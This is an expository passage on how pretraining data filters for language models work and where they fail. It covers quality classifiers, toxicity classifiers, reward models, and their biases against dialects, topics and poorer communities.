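$$p_{\text{filtered}}(x)=\frac{p_L(x)}{k}=\frac{p_H(x)}{k\,r(x)}\quad\text{if } r(x)\ge\tau,\text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The first expression is the truncated distribution described earlier. Nait Saada and colleagues point out that the second expression describes a filtered and reweighted version of the reference set. The classifier in effect discards the part of the reference set that looks most like the web. They argue that this usually helps, because a reference set also contains some poor text, which tends to be the part that resembles the web.

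The film-review example also suggests that as a filter gets stricter, a model's predictions of the reference set should first improve and then get worse in places. Suppose a third of the web is spam, and none of the reference set is. Removing the spam makes everything else one and a half times as probable, so a model trained on the result should predict the reference set better. If the filter also removes film reviews, the model has no training examples of the kind of text that makes up about 12% of the reference set, and it should predict that part worse.

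### Experiments with stricter filters

Nait Saada and colleagues found this pattern in models with 350 million parameters, trained on about 8 billion tokens each. They filtered RedPajama-V2, an open web corpus, with several reference sets and many values of $k$, always keeping enough text that no model trained on the same page twice. They measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy and its loss on the reference set.

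Question-answering accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter. The exception was a reference set of mathematical web pages, where the strictest filters made accuracy dip, probably because the text had become too specialised. Loss on the reference set, the text that defined quality, fell at first and then rose. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile as reference sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text, even though their accuracy was still improving. Both measures kept improving only when ARC-Easy itself was the reference set.

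To check their explanation, the researchers divided KnowledgePile into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter got stricter, loss on the highest-scoring tenth steadily fell, while loss on the lowest-scoring tenth rose sharply. They also tried importance sampling, a method that picks web text whose overall mix matches the reference set. With OpenOrca as the reference set, importance sampling gave lower loss on OpenOrca and lower benchmark accuracy than the classifier. This is good evidence that the classifier was selecting for something other than resemblance to its reference set.

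They also argue that filtered web text can be better training material than the reference set itself. Real reference sets are too small to train on, so they first used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web and treated that as a new reference set. A model trained on it reached 50.1% accuracy. They then used the new set as the reference for a second classifier, which picked the top 1% of the web, and a model trained on that 1% reached 53.8%. Because the new reference set was a fifth of the web, the result may show little more than that a strict filter beat a lenient one, and it is weaker evidence about carefully curated collections.

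The team also tested whether the scores rank web text by quality in another sense. If one set of documents is cleaner than another, a model trained on the cleaner set might predict even the dirtier set better than a model trained on the dirtier set, because clean text is easier to learn from. This held fairly well when the team made text dirtier by shuffling its words, but it failed for the classifier's ranking. Some models trained on pages with middling scores predicted the top-scoring 5% better than a model trained on that 5%, possibly because the middling pages were more varied.

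Real classifiers also respond to features that nobody had in mind. With OpenOrca as the reference set, short pages were more likely to score well, because OpenOrca's documents are shorter than most web pages. An ideal classifier would also favor short pages in this case, because shortness raises the density ratio when short documents are more common in the reference set than on the web. The bias disappeared only when the team used shorter web pages as negative examples.

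### Rewriting pages in Wikipedia's style

A classifier that predicts a language model's ratings has no reference set, so the density ratio doesn't apply to it directly, but its scores can still depend on style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb, the corpus FineWeb-Edu was drawn from. They had another language model, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, rewrite each page in the style of a Wikipedia article without changing the information. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar classifiers from Nvidia.

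After rewriting, the documents' mean FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Their average scores from Nvidia's classifiers started at almost the same level and rose further, to 1.59 and 1.60. Depending on the classifier, roughly 5 to 7% of documents failed the usual threshold of 3 before rewriting and passed it afterward. This is a large addition, because FineWeb-Edu keeps less than a tenth of its source text. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas examined.

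Part of the rise may reflect a real improvement in the pages. A strong language model probably removes clutter and puts the facts in a sensible order when it rewrites a page, and a page that is easier to follow may well teach better. The experiment can't separate this from a preference for an encyclopaedic tone. But it does suggest that rewriting can lift a page over the threshold without adding any information, and anyone who wants their pages in a training corpus could do the same.

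Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked whether the problem started with the small classifier or with the language model it copies. Master's students rated 100 documents by the same criteria, with three students rating each document. Their ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B.

The sampling method limits what we can conclude from this figure. The sample consists of documents whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, balanced across Llama's possible ratings. Selecting for large score changes favours pages on which style had an unusually large effect. Balancing the ratings gives high ones far more weight than they have on the web, where a typical page scores about 1. A sample with as many 5s as 1s will include many pages that Llama happened to overrate. The result is evidence that Llama can overrate pages, but it doesn't estimate how much Llama overrates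 an average page.

A constant gap would do little harm to a filter anyway. If all ratings are too high by the same amount, a developer who tests several thresholds will end up with a higher one. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) compared language models' quality ratings with people's in 35 languages and found that one model, Gemma-3-27B, often gave the wrong rating but still put documents in roughly the right order. Errors in the order matter more, and the rewriting experiment is better evidence of them than the 0.77 points.

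### Whose writing scores well

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues studied which writers a reference-set classifier favours. They rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description, using 240 million words of Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText (an open copy of WebText) and the same amount of Common Crawl. The rebuilt filter told new examples of the two sets apart with 92% accuracy.

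They ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, published between 2010 and 2019. School newspapers cover similar subjects across the country, and a school's location links it to official data such as house prices and education. The collection includes only schools that used one website template, so it probably misses the poorest and richest schools.

Topic affected scores the most. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points. Articles that used a first- or second-person pronoun, such as "I" or "you", scored 5 points lower. Together, these features explained about a third of the variation in scores.

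This is roughly what the density ratio predicts. News sites, which cover elections constantly, dominate OpenWebText. Writing about oneself is rare in an encyclopaedia and presumably much more common on the web. Length has the opposite effect to the one Nait Saada and colleagues found with OpenOrca, where shorter pages scored better. The direction depends on the reference set, not on whether a document's length suits its content.

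The team then averaged the scores for each of 968 schools and compared them with data about the school and its area. Larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated places scored higher, and public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones. Each effect is modest on its own. A one-point rise in the score goes with a rise of 14 percentage points in the share of people living in urban areas, a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees, a doubling of home values, or a quadrupling of school size.

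They add up, though. One public school might have 250 students and be in a county that is 80% rural, where 15% of local adults have a degree and the typical home is worth $100,000. Another might have 2,000 students and be in a county that is 5% rural, where 60% of local adults have a degree and the typical home is worth $800,000. The regression predicts that the second school's articles will score about 13 points higher on average. GPT-3's sampling rule is twice as likely to keep an article with a score of 0.38 as one with 0.25, although it would drop nearly all articles with either score.

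These results call for caution because the demographic measures explain only 14% of the variation between schools and overlap a lot. Adding the local Republican vote share meant that the effects of home values and rural location were no longer statistically significant. Adding the racial make-up of each school instead made the effect of home values disappear, and the percentages of Black and Hispanic students had no significant effect. The school-level regression also leaves out topic, so students in rich cities may score higher partly because they write more about national politics. That would weaken the claim that the filter penalises *how* poorer or rural students write, but it would not change whether their articles get into the corpus.

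Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter with other standards of good writing. They scored about 9,900 articles from factually reliable news sources and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference between the two groups. On 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, the filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored about 70 points higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, which tend to draw on personal experience. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than Pulitzer-winning fiction and non-fiction, and also lower than amateur fan fiction.

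These standards have biases too, as the team acknowledges, and few people would mind much if a model were trained on fewer plays. The news result is more troubling for outer alignment because people clearly want a model to be factually accurate. A classifier that uses only words and pairs of words can't check whether a claim is true, and unreliable news sites cover the same subjects in much the same vocabulary as reliable ones.

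### Usefulness as the definition of quality

Developers can reasonably reply to most of these complaints that they want text that produces better models, whether or not people consider it well written, and that they can test for this directly. OpenAI reported that its filter lowered GPT-3's loss on a range of other texts. DCLM and FineWeb both chose their filters by training models and comparing benchmark results.

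People may also be poor judges of what is useful for training. For *DataComp-LM*, 16 AI students and professors labelled 499 documents as good or bad for training a language model, after guidance on the tasks the model would face. The filter that agreed with them best ranked a good document above a bad one 82% of the time, but the model trained on its selections scored only about 28.5 on the benchmarks. Several fastText filters led to scores above 31, and the best and worst fastText filters agreed with the labellers about equally well, at around 73%. The team suspects people choose text that isn't varied enough.

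Reflection AI, by contrast, found that the two kinds of test agreed. Its own classifier came first in both and was 1.35 times as compute-efficient as DCLM's, measured by how well the trained models predicted general web text. Some classifiers may be better than others for most purposes.

Still, usefulness can determine what counts as quality only if tests of usefulness agree. In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu, DCLM, and mixtures of the two, using 350 billion tokens for each model.

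| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | 60% FineWeb-Edu, 40% DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 37.5 | 35.5 | 37.0 |
| ARC (school science) | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 41.9 | 40.8 | 41.9 |
| HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | 60.1 | 62.3 | 62.2 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.5 |
| PIQA (practical tasks) | 76.2 | 76.9 | 76.4 |

Models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored higher on the three tests that resemble school exams, and models trained on DCLM scored higher on the three about everyday situations. The researchers attribute this to content, since FineWeb-Edu favours educational pages and DCLM has more conversational ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the classifiers, because the two corpora also differ in how they were deduplicated, and the smallest gaps could be noise. But the pattern fits how the classifiers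 were made. FineWeb-Edu's classifier was trained on ratings of school-level educational value, and DCLM's on answers to people's questions.

The researchers settled on the 60/40 mixture, although on each of the six tests, one of the two corpora alone did at least as well. The compromise was sensible, but it required a judgment about what the model was for, because the tests could not determine how much an exam question should count against a question about everyday life. Nait Saada and colleagues likewise found that no reference set was best on every task, and Gururangan and colleagues argue that a truly general-purpose corpus doesn't exist.

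The usefulness defence therefore moves the preference from the choice of documents to the choice of tests. All six tests in the table are multiple-choice, but people mostly use language models for other things. The FineWeb paper acknowledges that its evaluation covered only academic benchmarks, and that tests closer to how people use models might be more reliable. If filtering had made a model worse at following a teenager's rambling first-person account of a problem, these benchmarks probably wouldn't show it.

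## What toxicity classifiers and reward models measure

Toxicity classifiers and reward models both learn from people's judgements of individual texts, so they seem closer to what people want than quality classifiers do. However, those people judged online comments or answers to questions, while developers apply the scores to web pages.

### How a toxicity label arises

The usual definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective API. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make someone leave a discussion.

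The definition of toxicity rests partly on a shaky prediction that a comment will drive readers away. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. They also point out that the instructions let raters mark a comment as toxic because it was rude or because it would drive people away, whereas the definition requires both.

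*Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2019) describes a typical training set of about 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments, a defunct platform. Several people rated each comment, and the label is the fraction of them who called it "toxic" or "very toxic".

The label counts "toxic" and "very toxic" answers the same, so it doesn't record how bad a comment is. If all ten raters call a mildly rude comment toxic, its label is 1.0. If five raters recognise a veiled threat and call it very toxic, and the other five miss it, its label is 0.5. A classifier trained on these labels estimates what share of people would call a text toxic. A developer who drops the top-scoring 5% therefore removes the texts most widely seen as toxic, which may not be the worst ones. Perspective also has separate scores for threats and severe toxicity, but Hartmann and colleagues found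 that later research mostly uses only the general score.

Even the general score is hard to interpret. Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, describes it as the likelihood that a reader would see the comment as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute this because, according to Jigsaw's technical notes, the scores are based on the assumption that half the comments in a collection are toxic. In the Civil Comments data, at least half the raters called a comment toxic in only about 8% of cases. A score of 0.8 means odds of four to one in a half-toxic collection. If only 8% of the comments are toxic, the odds fall to $4\times 8/92\approx 0.35$, or a probability of about 26%. This difference matters to a developer who drops everything above 0.5 and assumes that most of it was toxic, but not to one who drops a fixed share of the text, because the order of the scores stays the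 same.

Raters also disagree in systematic ways. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports a survey that asked 17,280 people to rate 20 comments each from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, to study how their interpretations differ. Jigsaw lists its own research in which raters' identities made a statistically significant difference to their labels on identity-related comments. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites an earlier study, *Annotators with Attitudes*, in which raters with more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. They were also more likely to apply that label to African American English, the rule-governed variety of English used by many Black Americans.

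### Harmless text that scores high

In the Civil Comments data, 14.9% of the comments that mention a group identity are toxic, compared with 6.8% of the others. A word like "gay" or "Muslim" is therefore evidence that a comment in this dataset is toxic, and a classifier trained on the data learns to treat the word as evidence of toxicity in any text. The way researchers collect examples can make this worse. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) reports that at most 3% of tweets are harmful, and that dataset builders therefore often search for hateful keywords and controversial topics instead of sampling at random.

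*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) gives an example from toxic-bert, an earlier classifier from Unitary. The sentence "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" scores 0.68. Replacing "Christian" with "Muslim" raises the score to 0.90. A filter with a threshold of 0.7 would keep the first sentence and drop the second.

Reichert and colleagues trained several simple classifiers and found that the false-positive rate was two to three times higher for comments that mentioned identities. One of them, a logistic regression, wrongly flagged 3% of harmless comments that mentioned an identity and 1% of other harmless comments. When the team rebalanced the training data so that toxic comments were equally common in both groups, the relative gap narrowed, but the two rates rose to 10% and 6%.

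Much of the dialect bias in toxicity classifiers comes from the human ratings used to train them. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that features of African American English correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect as offensive as they were other tweets. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) tested classifiers trained on five sets of tweets and found the same kind of bias in all five.

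In an experiment, Sap and colleagues also found that raters were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told which dialect it was probably in. The words had not changed, so at least some of the original labels reflected a misreading of the dialect. Those labels did not match what they were meant to measure, and a classifier's high accuracy in predicting them would hide the mismatch.

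Developers can reduce this bias in training. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect toxicity while ignoring signals of African American English. This substantially lowered its false-positive rate on the dialect and barely affected its overall performance. A small drop in measured performance is of little concern here, because a classifier that no longer reproduces the raters' mistakes won't match some of their labels.

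Ghimire still found the problem in toxic-bert, which gave 10,000 tweets in African American English an average toxicity score of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for 10,000 tweets in Standard American English. The comparison is rough because a statistical model assigned the dialects and Ghimire assumed that every tweet was harmless. The tweets in African American English also had higher average obscenity scores, so swearing may explain part of the gap. A developer who filters with this classifier would still remove high-scoring text, whatever the reason for its score.

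Quotation and counter-speech (replies that oppose hateful statements) cause a different kind of error, because they repeat the words of the abuse they describe or reject. HateCheck, a public test suite from 2021, contains hateful sentences, such as "That's only natural for a queer like you", and harmless ones that resemble them, such as "We fought hard for queer rights". Sabadin and colleagues ran five freely available systems on HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages. The results for English were as follows.

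| System | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Hate without slurs or insults missed | Ability to tell them apart (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |
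| Individual human raters | | | 0.99 |

For the four learned systems, the last column is the probability that a hateful sentence gets a higher score than a harmless one. The keyword list and the raters gave yes-or-no answers, so their figures are the average of their accuracy on the hateful sentences and their accuracy on the harmless ones. The toxicity classifier was barely better than guessing, so changing its threshold would only exchange one kind of error for the other.

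Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard are language models trained to judge whether a request to an assistant is harmful, not to detect hate speech. They still did much better, which suggests that weak classifiers cause part of the problem. But in Arabic, the larger Qwen3Guard missed 63.4% of the hateful sentences, while the small version missed 49.7%. Sabadin and colleagues work for or advise a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour. The test sentences are artificial, and the tests leave out the kind of text a pretraining filter would see most, such as long news reports that quote a slur once.

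Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of its input, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues say its documentation omits. A developer can split a longer page into pieces and score each one, but then has to combine the scores. Suppose a page has 40 pieces, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces. If the errors are independent and the developer uses the highest score, a harmless page has a 33% chance of being flagged. Averaging the scores can instead hide abuse. If one piece is abusive and scores 0.9, and the other 39 score 0.01, the page's average is about 0.03.

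### Harmful text that scores low

Some of the text that people would least want a model to imitate is polite. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of a message like "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could come from a child's older sister who is planning a surprise or from an adult stranger who is grooming the child. Any score that depends only on the words is the same in both cases. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public test set in any language that contains such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams, and nobody can say how often classifiers miss the harmful messages.

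Harmful advice can also sound calm and practical. *Towards Safer Pretraining* lists a web page about how to vomit quickly and quietly as an example of self-harm content. Someone with an eating disorder could use the page to hide the disorder, but such a page doesn't need rude language and is unlikely to make anyone leave a discussion. A low toxicity score would therefore be correct by Jigsaw's definition.

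A false claim about vaccines in the style of an encyclopaedia is neither rude nor disrespectful, and neither toxicity classifiers nor quality classifiers can check whether it is true. Even a strong language model with instructions about misinformation can be inconsistent. In one set of examples from *Towards Safer Pretraining*, the language-model judge rated a passage about vaccines damaging the brain as toxic, but rated one about microwaves causing cancer by changing DNA as neutral discussion.

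Scoring documents one at a time, however accurately, cannot detect a stereotype that appears only in the proportions of a corpus. A story in which the nurse is a woman is unobjectionable, and raters would give it a toxicity label of zero. But if nearly every nurse in the corpus is a woman, a model that imitates the corpus will learn to expect nurses to be women.

### Classifiers with categories of harm and intent

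*Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) introduced HarmFormer, a classifier built for web pages. In each of five categories of harm, it rates a page as toxic if the page promotes or carries out the harm, topical if it only discusses the subject, and safe otherwise. These ratings are much closer to what a developer wants to know than a prediction of whether readers would leave a discussion. HarmFormer takes up to 1,024 tokens at once, which covers far more of a page than 501 characters.

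The labels came mostly from a language model. Two Microsoft experts rated each of 491 web pages, and the team developed a detailed prompt that led GPT-4 Omni to give similar ratings. GPT-4 Omni then used the prompt to label three million pages, and about 250,000 of them became HarmFormer's training data. The two published accuracy figures are F1 scores for the "toxic" rating. One measures the prompted model's agreement with the experts, and the other measures HarmFormer's agreement with the prompted model.

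| Category | Prompt against experts | HarmFormer against prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Ideological harm, including misinformation | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Sexual content | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Any toxic content | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The team calculated HarmFormer's headline score of 0.85 by treating the prompt's ratings as correct, and didn't report how well HarmFormer agrees with the experts. On self-inflicted harm, HarmFormer matched the prompt's ratings well, but the prompt's precision against the experts' ratings was only 0.59. That figure is uncertain because the experts' set had only 12 toxic pages of this kind. The team also refined the prompt to do well on the expert-rated pages, so 0.83 may be too high.

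Both did best on sexual content, which is probably the easiest category to recognise from its vocabulary. They did worst on hate and ideological harm, where the rating depends more on intent or truth. HarmFormer was designed with quotation in mind, but most of its false positives were still pages that reported a hateful statement or a violent incident without endorsing it.

On the same 491 pages, Perspective had an F1 score of 0.63 and found 51% of the toxic pages. The team had split the pages into 500-character pieces and used each page's highest score. On a separate public set of short texts from OpenAI, HarmFormer scored 0.73, Perspective 0.66, and the prompt 0.80. HarmFormer is probably better than Perspective for filtering web pages, though its lead on short texts is modest.

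The same prompt gave very different results with other language models. Its F1 score against the experts was 0.64 with Gemini 2 Flash and 0.35 with Gemma 2 27B. What a classifier measures therefore depends on the model as well as the written definition of harm, because models apply the same definition differently.

### The closure of Perspective API

Perspective API will close on December 31, 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says that demand for a standalone tool has fallen and that it won't help users move to a replacement. The service has been important for language models as well as comment sections. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), a Jigsaw manager said that companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data.

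Jigsaw retrained Perspective over the years without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Two developers who used the same Perspective threshold in different years may therefore have applied quite different filters. Nobody will be able to rerun either filter after December.

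Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can keep studying Perspective after it shuts down. Its definition of toxicity will also remain in use, because Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions.

### Reward models compare answers to the same question

The two texts in a reward model's training comparisons are usually answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same prompt $x$. In the standard Bradley–Terry method, the model assigns each answer a score $r$, and training adjusts the scores so that they predict the choices:

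$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))\bigr)}$$

This formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the prediction, so training doesn't determine how scores for different prompts should compare.

A developer selecting data needs that comparison. Suppose people have rated, from 0 to 4, four answers, two to each of two questions, and the developer wants to keep the best two.

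| Answer | Human rating | Reward score | Score after adding 6 to question A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first answer | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| A, second answer | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| B, first answer | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| B, second answer | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The reward model scores the better answer higher for both questions, so its accuracy is 100%. But the two highest scores belong to the answers to question B, whose average rating is 1.5, compared with an expected 2.5 for two answers picked at random. With the scores in the last column, the accuracy is still 100%, but the developer keeps the answers to question A, which average 3.5. The two reward models get the same result on the usual accuracy tests.

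In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested how well reward models select answers across prompts. They took 378 prompts from the public HelpSteer dataset, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They scored all 1,512 answers with six reward models and kept the top-scoring 30% for each model. The selected answers had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for selection by the ratings themselves. The scores were clearly useful across prompts, even though half of the models had been trained only on pairs, but they achieved only about 40 to 55% of the possible improvement over random selection.

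Nearly all of the shortfall came from taking answers from the wrong prompts. Taking them from the right prompts could have raised the average by 0.36 to 0.48 points without changing the order of answers within any prompt. Correcting that order would then have added at most 0.055 points.

The researchers also had small language models write extra answers to each prompt, and subtracted the average score of those answers from each original answer's score. This changed how scores compared across prompts but preserved every ranking within a prompt. The ratings of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points, so the subtraction had removed some useful information on these prompts.

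In a second experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained their own reward models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. All versions learned the rating differences between answers to the same prompt. One version also learned each prompt's correct average rating, another learned averages shuffled among the prompts, and a third learned no averages. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version with correct averages selected answers rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by the version with none. Yet the version with no averages was slightly more accurate at comparing answers to the same prompt (76.1% compared with 75.3%), so a developer relying on the usual accuracy test would have chosen the version that was worse at selecting data.

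These differences are modest and may not lead to better models. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained language models on answers selected in different ways and detected no difference between the resulting models. They also scored only chat responses and summaries of news articles.

Web pages are a harder case because they have no prompt. The researchers came closest to testing this when they replaced every prompt with the same general instruction. They compared each original prompt's average reward score with its average human rating, and the correlation was between 0.40 and 0.58 with the real prompts but between −0.03 and 0.15 with the general instruction. People can't judge an answer well without its question either, so this result doesn't prove that reward models would fail on pages that make sense on their own. But it gives little reason to expect that a score meant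 for answers will rank web pages by quality.

One way to avoid the problem is to compare documents directly, as Cui and colleagues did with their small datasets. If the comparisons connect all the documents, the wins and losses put them on a common scale. The scale measures whatever the judge thought made one document more useful than another.

### Whose preferences the labels hold

Korbak's point that a single number may be too crude also applies to toxicity labels. Suppose one rater in ten belongs to a group that a coded insult targets. Only that rater recognises the insult, so the label is 0.1 and most filters would keep the text. Now suppose members of the group use a reclaimed slur as a friendly greeting. The same rater finds it harmless, but the other nine call it toxic, so the label is 0.9. In both cases, the rater who understood the text best has almost no effect on the label.

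Jigsaw never documented who Perspective's raters were. Hartmann and colleagues note that outsiders can measure Perspective's bias against a dialect but can't trace the cause, which might be the choice of raters, their instructions or the comments they saw. In HelpSteer, each answer's helpfulness rating reflects only one person's judgment.

One could reasonably reply that some shared standard is unavoidable, because a filter has to keep or drop each document and raters will never agree about all of them. Training on every document instead would treat abuse as equally worth copying. Averaging several raters' views at least prevents one person's opinion from deciding which documents are kept.

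This is a good answer to anyone who expects a score to satisfy everybody, but it doesn't show that a standard for moderating comment sections is the right one for choosing what a model learns. Hartmann and colleagues accept that a legitimate standard doesn't require consensus. They want the affected communities to help define toxicity, and they want developers to record how different groups of raters disagree instead of averaging their ratings. A developer could then see, for example, that a text was labeled 0.5 because young raters found it harmless and older ones found it offensive, but would still have to decide whether to keep the text.

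## How classifier bias reaches the base model

A classifier's mistakes affect the base model only if they change its training data. For example, a toxicity classifier can be biased against a dialect, wrongly flagging harmless text in it more often than other harmless text. The filter therefore keeps less text in the dialect, which shrinks the dialect's share of the corpus. A model trained on that corpus has a higher loss on the dialect and may misread it, write it badly or avoid it. The same can happen with text about a group, such as women or gay people, and with text that a quality classifier scores low, such as school newspapers from poorer and more rural places.

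Researchers can check the first three steps by running filters over text, but checking the last two requires training models on the filtered text, which takes far more compute.

### From error rates to a share of the corpus

Suppose a dialect makes up a share $s$ of the text, and a filter keeps a fraction $k_d$ of the dialect and $k_r$ of everything else. The dialect's share after filtering is

$$s'=\frac{s\,k_d}{s\,k_d+(1-s)\,k_r}$$

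If the dialect makes up 1% of the text before filtering, and the filter keeps 10% of it and 22% of the rest, its share falls to $0.001/(0.001+0.2178)$, or about 0.46%. A developer who trains on what remains has a tenth as much text in the dialect as before. If the developer filters more of the web to restore the original volume, the dataset still has less than half as much.

Filtering multiplies a rare dialect's share of the text by roughly $k_d/k_r$, where $k_d$ and $k_r$ are the fractions of the dialect and of the remaining text that the filter keeps. A large gap in flagging rates can therefore matter little when the filter is lenient. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found that Perspective scored 27.9% of tweets in African American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% in White-aligned English (the varieties typical of white Americans).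 A filter with that threshold would keep 72.1% and 84.6% of them, respectively, so a dialect with 1% of the text would fall only to 0.85%.

A strict filter makes the same bias much more damaging. Suppose the dialect scores half a standard deviation worse on average than other text, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve. A filter that keeps 85% of other text will keep 70% of the dialect, while one that keeps 22% of other text will keep only 10% of the dialect, as in the first example.

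### What filters remove

C4, a corpus made from a 2019 web crawl, excludes any page containing a word from a fixed list. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) compared the corpus with and without this filter. The filter removed 42% of the documents that a dialect detector labelled as African American English and 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled as White-aligned English. By the formula above, the share of African American English fell by nearly 40%.

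*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used the same detector on 12 open corpora. The shares of documents that the detector labelled as African American English, which the paper calls African American Language, include the following.

| Corpus | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 without the word list | 0.11% |
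| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

Most of these corpora differ in their sources as well as their filters, so the table can't show what filtering did. FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu are easier to compare, because FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb. The share in FineWeb-Edu is about one-thirtieth of the share in FineWeb. Some of that drop isn't bias, since a filter for educational pages should remove song lyrics and casual chat in any dialect.

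The word list also changed which kind of African American English remained in C4. Sentences that omit a form of "to be", as in "he at home", were the most common feature of the dialect before the filter and much less prominent after it. Deas and colleagues suggest that such changes could affect speakers differently by region and class.

These counts depend on a detector that often misidentifies the dialect. Three native speakers read 1,054 of the texts it had picked out of C4. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the detector gave a probability of 50–60%, but in only 23.0% of those to which it gave 90% or more. Many of the texts it misidentified were lists of search terms and the names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The readers also thought that 51% of the C4 texts that did contain the dialect's features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some of these came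 from companies imitating the dialect on social media.

Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters on RedPajama-v2 documents that the detector had assigned to one of two dialects with at least 80% probability. Thirteen of the filters, including ones for language and toxicity, gave lower average scores to the documents labelled as African American English. This is the study's best-known result, but the detector's errors weaken it. In C4, only about 30% of documents above that 80% mark really contained the dialect, and a good filter should remove mislabelled documents such as lists of search terms. Two of the three exceptions were trained to recognise text like Wikipedia's, and may have scored lists of artists higher because they look a little like encyclopaedia pages. The comparison also used average scores, which don't determine how many documents a filter drops at its actual threshold.

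The researchers then tested the filters on text from known sources, which avoids the detector's errors for the most natural speech. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of conversations between speakers of the dialect than to keep tweets or hip-hop lyrics. But such transcripts are rare on the web, so a developer's choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter. Deas and colleagues trained no models, so their results cover only the steps that produce the corpus.

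*Dolma* found little bias when it ran its toxicity classifier on Reddit comments from forums for particular countries. At every threshold, the proportion marked as toxic differed by less than five percentage points between any two countries. The check assumes that most commenters live in the country and speak its variety of English, and that the forums contain about the same amount of real abuse. If so, a gap of five points would barely change any country's share of a leniently filtered corpus. The check compared countries, so it doesn't contradict the result for African American English, a dialect within one country. Dolma's toxicity classifier was one of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested, and it scored African American English lower.

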